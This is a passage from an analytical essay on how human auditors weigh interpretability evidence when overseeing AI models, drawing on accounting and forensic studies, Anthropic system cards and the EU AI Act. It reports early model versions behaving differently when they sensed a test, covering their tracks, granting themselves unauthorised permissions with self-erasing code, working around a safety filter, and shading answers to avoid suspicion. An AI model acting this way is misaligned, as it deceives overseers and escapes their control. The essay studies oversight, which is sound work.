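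The researchers also varied how the bank had valued the property behind its loans. When the bank had used a structured method based on market data, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the contradictory evidence came from people and $11.2 million if it came from the AI system. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, which is not a reliable difference. The structured method looked more objective but was not, because management had chosen the two most aggressive of the three price indices that the audit firm examined.

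Auditors rated the evidence from the bank's structured method more highly regardless of where the contradictory evidence came from, but only those who received the contradictory evidence from the AI system made a smaller correction as a result. For someone overseeing an AI model, the closest equivalent to the structured method might be a well-organised transcript. The overseer could give it more weight when the only evidence against it comes from an interpretability tool. However, the result depends on excluding 29 people who had misidentified basic features of the case. If they are included, the interaction between the source of the contradictory evidence and the bank's method is not statistically significant.

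*Evidence Specificity and Auditors’ Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists* (Commerford and Holman, 2022) tested whether a fuller explanation changes the weight auditors give to AI evidence. In the study, 98 audit managers, with seven years' experience on average, considered the case of an insurer that had set aside $560 million for claims. The audit firm's specialist, again either a human or an AI system, put the figure at $588 million because it expected people to drive more after the pandemic. Some managers received a brief outline of the specialist's method and assumptions. Others also received five specific reasons for the forecast, such as a sharp rise in air travel. These are the average corrections the managers proposed, in millions of dollars.

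| Explanation | Human specialist | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 19.2 | 12.8 |
| Detailed | 15.7 | 16.7 |

Managers gave the AI system's evidence less weight than a human specialist's when the explanation was brief, but there was no reliable difference when it was detailed. Detail seems to have raised reliance on the AI system and lowered reliance on people, but neither change was clearly significant on its own, even by the researchers' one-sided tests. About 18 per cent of managers misremembered which kind of specialist they had.

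The five reasons explained the forecast but also added evidence for it, so managers may have relied more on the AI system because its forecast was better supported. That can't explain why they seemed to rely less on human specialists who gave the same reasons. Commerford and Holman suggest that detail helps auditors understand an unfamiliar system but gives them more to criticize in an expert they would otherwise have trusted.

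This suggests that overseers may discount a bare score from an interpretability tool more than a reading that comes with reasons. But when a tool describes activations in English, some of the details may be false. A company's description of a tool may also affect overseers' reliance on it. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that in a later study, two of the same researchers, Commerford and Jenny Ulla, found that a firm's description of how its AI adapts influences how much people rely on it.

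The two experiments show that auditors gave the same evidence different weights depending on its supposed source. Neither experiment had a correct answer, so neither can show that the AI system deserved more weight. Earlier research that Commerford and Holman review found that auditors are also inconsistent with human specialists, sometimes accepting their conclusions at face value and sometimes treating contrary evidence in the specialists' work as irrelevant.

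### Internal evidence in published safety reports

AI companies often release a new model with a system card that describes the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour.

Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that those tools found internal features for "fake or suspicious content" that grew stronger during training and became active when researchers tried to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. A later commentary, *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, reports second-hand that the misalignment rate rose from zero before this intervention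 to 8 per cent after it.

This evidence was a reason to trust the model's good test results less. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had a similar concern because it could not rule out that the model's low rate of deception was partly due to its awareness of being tested, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic nevertheless described the model as its most aligned yet and released it.

Two Anthropic documents dated 7 April 2026 describe in much more detail how the company used interpretability evidence for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) contains the test results, and the *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gives the company's assessment of the risk that the model would take harmful actions on its own. The table pairs the main findings with the conclusions they supported.

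| Interpretability evidence | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests | This was rare enough for the tests, with other evidence, to give a reasonably full picture |
| Suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased its cooperation with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking | Test awareness was unlikely to have undermined the assessment |
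| Features for concealment were active when early versions covered their tracks | Those versions were aware that they were being deceptive |
| A limited amount of internal investigation of recent models | Further reassurance that earlier models were not hiding bad intentions |

The first two findings helped Anthropic decide how far to trust its behavioural tests, and each has weaknesses. Researchers looked for private suspicion using a tool that describes activations in English. The tool flagged only seven of about 2,700 turns in ordinary coding sessions, so it wasn't finding suspicion everywhere, but it agreed only weakly with a second method, a probe for test awareness.

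Anthropic called data from real use inside the company its "primary mitigation" for test awareness, and relied on the suppression experiments mainly for extreme situations that ordinary use might not cover. It acknowledged that it had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably reveal misbehaviour that appears only when a situation seems real. It also had not used suppression in its most realistic tests.

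Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but higher than for previous models. It considered six routes to serious harm and listed factors that made each less likely, such as monitoring, security and the model's probable lack of any tendency to attempt it. It did not list any current interpretability finding as a separate factor, although such findings contributed to its judgement about the model's tendencies.

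Later system cards also used internal evidence mainly to qualify behavioural results. In June 2026, Anthropic used behavioural tests to compare Claude Mythos 5 with earlier models, then added that interpretability analyses indicated the model knew when its reckless actions were transgressive. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appeared to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

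### Would the decisions have been different?

The first of Anthropic's two main decisions about access to Mythos Preview was whether to let its own staff use an early version widely, including as an agent with access to internal systems. Anthropic held the model back for 24 hours while a team ran about a dozen sets of checks, one of which included an automated audit with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Internal use began on 24 February 2026.

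The suppressed audit apparently agreed with the other checks, so removing it would probably not have changed the recommendation. The audit could still have been worth running, because if it had shown a sharp rise in dangerous behaviour, that might have stopped the deployment. The model's most worrying behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use by staff. Anthropic attributes this partly to the short testing period and to the difficulty of simulating long sessions.

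The second decision was to give the model only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic says this was largely because of the model's hacking abilities, which it measured by what the model could do. If so, it would probably have restricted access even without interpretability evidence. The finding that early versions represented their own behavior as deceptive made those versions look worse, but Anthropic did not give it as a reason.

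Internal evidence had its clearest practical effect during training. Researchers tracked features for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour, flagged transcripts in which these were unusually active, and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. In one case, a bug had left the model without the tool to delete files, so it emptied them instead, and a feature for guilt was active as it did so. The researchers worried that training on such cases might teach the model to ignore restrictions. Anthropic reports that it sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring found, but it doesn't specify which ones or whether reading the transcripts alone would have revealed them.

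The outside scrutiny described in these documents focused on outputs. A staff member at METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors the model's actions and written reasoning, and found several new weaknesses. Other outside testers examined the model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* presents the concealment finding alongside the behavioural incidents, as further evidence that advanced models are becoming harder to control.

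### The missing comparison

Karvonen and colleagues, who found no benefit from activation-reading tools in the CHIVE experiment, point out that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards have no transcript-only baseline, so it is generally impossible to tell how much the tools added. They recommend separating what a reader could have seen in the transcript from what only the tools revealed. Three of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

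In one case from the Mythos Preview card, an early version of the model saw the answer to a problem after being told not to look at it. It then widened the margin of error on its own answer, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight." Features for avoiding suspicion were active at that point, but the model's written reasoning already showed that it was hiding something. The internal evidence was more informative about the earlier search that exposed the answer. No worrying features were active when the model wrote that search, which suggested that the exposure really was an accident.

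In the other case, an early version gave itself permissions it wasn't meant to have, using code that erased itself afterwards. A comment in the code gave a plausible innocent reason for the erasure, but the tool that describes activations described it as a "cleanup to avoid detection." This description favoured concealment over the innocent explanation. But the model had already described its approach as "sneaky," and a careful reader might have reached the same conclusion from that.

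Karvonen and colleagues also warn that statements about what a model believed often imply an untested causal claim. In another Mythos Preview case, a safety filter blocked a script that would have bypassed permission checks, and the model planned a workaround. Features for secrecy and rule-breaking were active, while the English description suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. These readings alone can't establish that the model would have stopped if it had considered the workaround illegitimate.

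For some other cases, Anthropic did test causes by changing the model's activations, and the results show how easily someone could misread a feature. A feature for unsafe code was active while an early version of the model searched for login credentials. When researchers strengthened the feature, the model searched less and often refused to continue. They concluded that the feature represented both the risky action and a negative view of it. Someone who knew only that the feature was active might have thought it encouraged the search.

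Karvonen and colleagues also note that researchers often take readings after the model has acted, and that a representation of past deception may differ from an intention to deceive. They add that researchers tend to investigate cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising. Such outputs may be more informative than the average reading in CHIVE, so the experiment could underestimate the tools' value in practice.

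Karvonen and colleagues still defend using the tools. A reading that agrees with the transcript can strengthen a conclusion even if it reveals nothing new, and the tools provide evidence about internal states that no other method can obtain. For example, a tool that detects that a model suspects a test without saying so gives assessors a reason to check whether the model behaves differently elsewhere. But agreement is much weaker evidence if the tool partly reconstructs the transcript, as activation oracles can.

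### What a published report can't reveal

A published report shows which evidence its writers cited, but not what persuaded the people who made the decision. Yoo's experiment with an AI auditor showed that citations are a poor guide to whether evidence was used soundly, and an interpretability finding may appear in a system card because it is scientifically interesting. A finding may also have influenced people without appearing in the published version. Anthropic, for example, redacted parts of its risk report, but some staff could read the full text.

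These documents also come from a single company, so we can't tell from them how much weight other developers give to internal evidence. In the accounting experiments, researchers could change the supposed source of the evidence and see how much auditors' recommendations changed. But nobody can repeat Anthropic's February review without the suppressed audit, and the published account doesn't include how research leaders weighed that audit against the other checks.

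## How can an oversight protocol make internal evidence count?

An organisation that wants to know whether internal evidence affects its verdicts has to plan for this before an audit begins. It can't tell from the final report, because auditors can cite internal evidence they didn't use. No published study appears to have tested such plans on people who audit language models with interpretability tools, so the support for them comes from forensic science, medicine and experiments with AI advice.

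### Recording a verdict before the reading appears

An oversight protocol can measure how an internal reading changes an auditor's judgment by having the auditor rate a model's risk twice, first from the transcript alone and then after seeing the reading. If the rating goes from 35 to 60, the shift is 25 points. If the auditor sees both together and gives a single rating of 60, nobody can tell what the reading contributed. Psychologists call this sequence of judgment, advice and final judgment a judge-advisor system. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes it as a classic framework in research on AI-assisted decisions.

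Forensic examiners use a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. A fingerprint examiner describes the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the procedure also limits how far examiners may change their first description and requires them to document any change. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on this kind of sequence partly because circular reasoning had contributed to a wrong identification.

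Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI system's answer from that of its explanation by having people answer in stages. They gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. People were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, even though their accuracy did not improve at that stage.

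Auditors may change their rating of a model just because they were asked to rate it twice, so a changed rating doesn't prove that the content of a reading influenced them. Researchers can measure this effect by asking some auditors to rate the transcript again with no new evidence.

A more serious problem is that people who commit to a verdict may then defend it. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eight of them recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI system's conclusions. They then changed only 70 of their 10,560 findings, and only about 5 per cent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. The AI was right 94 per cent of the time and these radiologists 90 per cent, so revising more would probably have made them more accurate.

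The other 11 radiologists saw the AI's conclusions from the start and agreed with them slightly more often. On findings that experts seldom dispute, they were right 62 per cent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 66 per cent for those who had committed first. When the AI was right, they were right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent. With so few radiologists, these differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that committing first makes people slightly less likely to follow the AI's advice, whether it is good or bad.

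The procedure could therefore cause the neglect it is meant to detect. An organisation can reduce this risk by first asking auditors for a provisional rating instead of a pass or fail. It can also test for the problem by showing some auditors all the evidence at once. If their verdicts follow the readings more closely than the final verdicts of auditors who committed first, early commitment is probably making auditors give the readings less weight.

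Commitment did not slow the radiologists, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. It would have a greater drawback in an audit where the auditor chooses what to ask, because a feature label can suggest a line of questioning, and an auditor who can't see the label until the end can't pursue it. A second round of questions would fix this, but the shift in the auditor's judgment would then reflect new outputs as well as the internal reading. Forensic scientists have a similar difficulty, and *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it remains unclear how investigators could apply sequential unmasking when they examine a scene.

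### Hiding test cases among the real ones

Yoo's AI auditor cited readings from the wrong case almost as often as genuine ones. Irrelevant evidence can also sway people. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared the face of an unknown criminal with three supposed matches. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal when that candidate had been randomly assigned a high similarity score. Random information about a candidate's past crimes had a similar effect.

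An organisation can check for this by occasionally pairing a transcript with readings from a different model. It could also borrow the evidence line-up from forensic science, in which examiners pick the correct reference sample from a set that includes decoys. An auditor might have to pick which of four readings belongs with a transcript.

These tests work only for readings with recognisable content. If a probe produces only a deception score of 0.8, an auditor can't know that the score came from another model, so it would be unfair to count relying on it as a mistake. Auditors who expect fakes may also start to discount genuine readings. The organisation has to identify every fake before anyone acts on the verdict.

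Swapped readings catch auditors who trust internal evidence too easily, but an organisation also needs cases with clean outputs and a warning only in the internals, to catch auditors who ignore that evidence. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others misread evidence of the defect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

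Cases of this kind take a lot of work to build. Researchers have to plant a defect, make sure ordinary tests don't expose it, and confirm that the tool's output reveals it. Without the last step, an auditor might fail only because the tool missed the defect. The set also needs sound models with clean outputs, including some whose internal readings are alarming for harmless reasons. Otherwise, auditors could get a perfect score by rejecting every model with a worrying feature label.

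A good score on planted defects shows that an auditor can respond to internal evidence, but the same response may not improve verdicts on ordinary models.

### Separate assessors and a fixed rule

An auditor who has just read a polite transcript may explain away worrying internal evidence, much as data scientists explained away a planted fault in a chart. One solution is to have one person score the outputs and another score the internal evidence, with neither seeing the other's material. This requires more staff, at least one of whom must understand the interpretability tools.

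It also removes context needed to understand the readings. In AuditBench, for example, labels about AI governance became useful only when the agent questioned the model about policy. Some conclusions also depend on both kinds of evidence. The two assessors could score the case separately and then discuss it, keeping their original scores on file. Those scores may still be less independent than they look if the tool partly reconstructs the transcript.

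An auditor who then combines the scores by overall impression can ignore the internal evidence without saying so, whereas a fixed rule gives it the same weight every time. This consistency is why statistical models of human judges often outperform the judges.

In the earlier example, ten of the 100 models are defective, and six of those ten visibly misbehave. Suppose the first assessor flags those six, and the second flags three of the four models with hidden defects along with nine of the 90 sound models. If a flag from either assessor triggers more testing, the organisation catches nine defective models instead of six, but it also delays nine sound ones. If it acts only when both assessors flag a model, all four models with hidden defects pass.

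The closest experimental evidence for a fixed rule comes from a second study by Cohen and colleagues, in which 100 people solved similar puzzles. The AI was right on 60 per cent of them. One group also saw the probability the AI gave to each possible answer, and scored 60.5 per cent. The researchers then applied a rule to that group's answers, replacing a person's answer with the AI's only when the AI's highest probability was far enough above its second highest.

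The rule was 69.5 per cent accurate overall. It accepted 95.0 per cent of the AI's correct answers, up from 75.8 per cent, but corrected only 31.2 per cent of the AI's mistakes, down from 37.5 per cent. For an auditor, missing more mistakes might outweigh the gain in overall accuracy. The researchers calculated these figures from answers they already had, so they don't show how people would behave under such a rule.

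A rule depends on good weights and ignores anything an auditor notices that isn't in the scores. Organisations can let auditors override the rule if they give a reason, then check how often the overrides are right. But they would also need to track how often auditors override it, since emergency doctors almost stopped using a helpful formula once it became optional.

### Testing claims about causes

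An auditor might see signs of test awareness in a model's activations and conclude that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. Karvonen and colleagues regard such conclusions as only suggestive until an intervention tests them. A protocol could count them only after the auditor has suppressed the relevant features, or removed the clues that reveal the test, and checked whether the model's behaviour changes.

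A test that changes a model's activations needs a control, because almost any large change to them can affect the model's behaviour. Yoo's test of Gemma's activations, for example, compared the candidate layers with random ones. Rewording the prompt removed the effect Yoo found, so a protocol should also require effects to survive rewording.

Interventions need access to the model and specialist time, which may delay a release. Their results can also mislead, because altered activations may put a model in a state it would never reach by itself, and a model whose behaviour doesn't change may have another route to the same answer. Requiring an intervention for every use of internal evidence, including claims about what a model represented rather than why it acted, would therefore be excessive.

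### The missing study, worked through

Nobody has published this lens-model study, but it could be fairly small. For example, 40 auditors could each judge the same 60 cases, with the researchers knowing which models are defective. Each case file would contain a model's outputs, its written reasoning and a reading of its internals. Independent raters would score how suspicious each of these three cues looks, without seeing the other two or knowing whether the model is defective. The researchers would choose cases in which the three cues are roughly uncorrelated, and the auditors would rate each model's risk from 0 to 100.

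Auditors should give verdicts rather than answer questions about the readings. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues had some people predict an AI system's decisions from its explanations and others make their own decisions with the system's help. Results on the first task did not predict results on the second. The researchers point out that prediction tasks force people to consider explanations they might otherwise ignore.

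Regression then estimates each auditor's weights. If the cues explain 65 per cent of the variance in an auditor's ratings, the standard error of one weight is

√((1 − 0.65) / (60 − 3 − 1)) = √(0.35 / 56) ≈ 0.08

If an auditor's true weight on the internal reading is 0.1, that weight is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the study couldn't show whether the auditor used the reading at all. An individual's weight would have to be about 0.16 to be distinguishable from zero. But the average over 40 similar auditors has a standard error of 0.079 / √40, or about 0.0125, so an average weight of 0.1 would be eight standard errors from zero.

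That precision depends on the auditors' errors being independent. If the auditors' true weights vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the average rises to about 0.034. An average of 0.1 would still be detectable, though it would describe few individuals well. Shared errors have a larger effect. If all the auditors react to something in the transcripts that the raters didn't score, and this accounts for half of the unexplained variance, the standard error rises to about 0.057. An average of 0.1 would then no longer be clearly detectable. Giving auditors different sets of cases would reduce this problem, but researchers would need more models.

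Estimates of the true weights become more precise with more cases, but not with more auditors. If the cues explain 45 per cent of the variance in the truth, the standard error of a true weight is about 0.10 with 60 cases and 0.03 with 600. Researchers could therefore score the cues for several hundred models but show auditors only some of those models.

They could also add 12 cases with swapped readings and analyse these separately. The table gives four possible results.

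| Result | True weight of the reading | Auditors' weight | Response to a swapped reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect | 0.5 | 0.1 | Verdicts hardly change |
| Justified discounting | 0 | 0.1 | Verdicts hardly change |
| Misuse | 0 | 0.5 | Verdicts follow the wrong reading |
| Sound use | 0.5 | 0.5 | Auditors notice the mismatch |

Suppose auditors give average weights of 0.70 to outputs, 0.39 to written reasoning and 0.10 to the internal reading. If the true weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.5, an auditor who uses the average weights has an achievement of 0.41, while an equally consistent auditor with the right proportions would reach 0.54. The first auditor would be neglecting the internal reading. If the reading's true weight is 0 and the other two true weights stay the same, the first auditor's achievement is 0.36, almost exactly the maximum for someone that consistent. Giving a worthless reading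 a little weight would then do no measurable harm.

An auditor might also misuse a valid reading by getting the direction of a feature's effect wrong. For example, an auditor could have assumed that the unsafe-code feature in Claude Mythos Preview made the model search more for login credentials, when it made the model search less, and so counted the evidence in the wrong direction.

At 20 minutes a file, the 72 cases would take each auditor 24 hours. Finding the models would be harder. AuditBench has 56, but they share 14 behaviours, so they provide less independent evidence than 56 unrelated models would. Prepared files would also leave out the part of an audit in which people decide what to investigate, and uncorrelated cues may be unlike those in real audits. Finding out how much these simplifications matter would require a second study with naturally occurring cases.

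### When outputs are the better guide

Auditors who fall back on outputs are often doing the right thing. Checking a wrong answer against a source will usually reveal the error, whatever the model's activations contain. If the question is what in a prompt caused a behaviour, as in CHIVE, an auditor can settle it by editing the prompt.

Even a valid reading can make verdicts worse if auditors give it too much weight. Suppose a score for a model's outputs correlates 0.5 with the truth, and a protocol requires auditors to give equal weight to that score and a reading uncorrelated with it. If the reading is also uncorrelated with the truth, the combined score correlates only 0.35 with the truth. The reading must correlate at least 0.21 with the truth before the combined score beats the outputs alone. A weaker reading could still help if it had a smaller weight, but auditors would need to know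 what weight to use.

Required readings may also make people more confident than the evidence justifies, as the explanations did in the staged puzzles. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports exploratory results in which explanations led people to rely on an AI system more, largely when its prediction was wrong, and people's accuracy did not meaningfully change. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve their quality.

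Explanations can be very useful when people can check them. Cohen and colleagues also tested 80 people on logic questions from a law school entrance exam. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5 per cent of the time, while those who also saw a language model's explanation were right 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the AI alone. With explanations, people corrected 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes, up from 27.5 per cent. Readers can follow an argument about logic and spot a bad step, but they can rarely do this with a description of activations.

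A sensible policy would require internal evidence only for the kinds of defect where a tool has already improved predictions over a transcript-only baseline. For other defects, auditors could use the tool's readings to decide what to test next, but not as grounds for passing a model. A false alarm would then take up some testing time, but false reassurance would not help a defective model pass. The weakness of this policy is that tools are validated on planted defects, and nobody may have thought to plant the defects that matter most.

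### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a way that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limitations, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

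The article's wording on interpretation includes the phrase "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available." This allows interpretability evidence but doesn't require it, and the article doesn't specify how much weight it should have. It presents these tools as an aid to understanding outputs and has no separate provision for inspecting a model's internals for hidden defects.

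The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard, as Sieck and Arkes found when they merely showed people their overconfidence. A provider could warn overseers about automation bias without anyone checking whether the warning helps them catch more mistakes. Hidden test cases would measure that directly.

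For some systems that identify people from biometric data, the article also requires at least two competent people to verify each identification separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in law enforcement and migration. Both people verify the same identification, so this differs from giving outputs and internal evidence to separate assessors, but it shows that the law can prescribe a procedure as well as a state of mind.

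Article 14 does not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, along with the other requirements for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, it will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.
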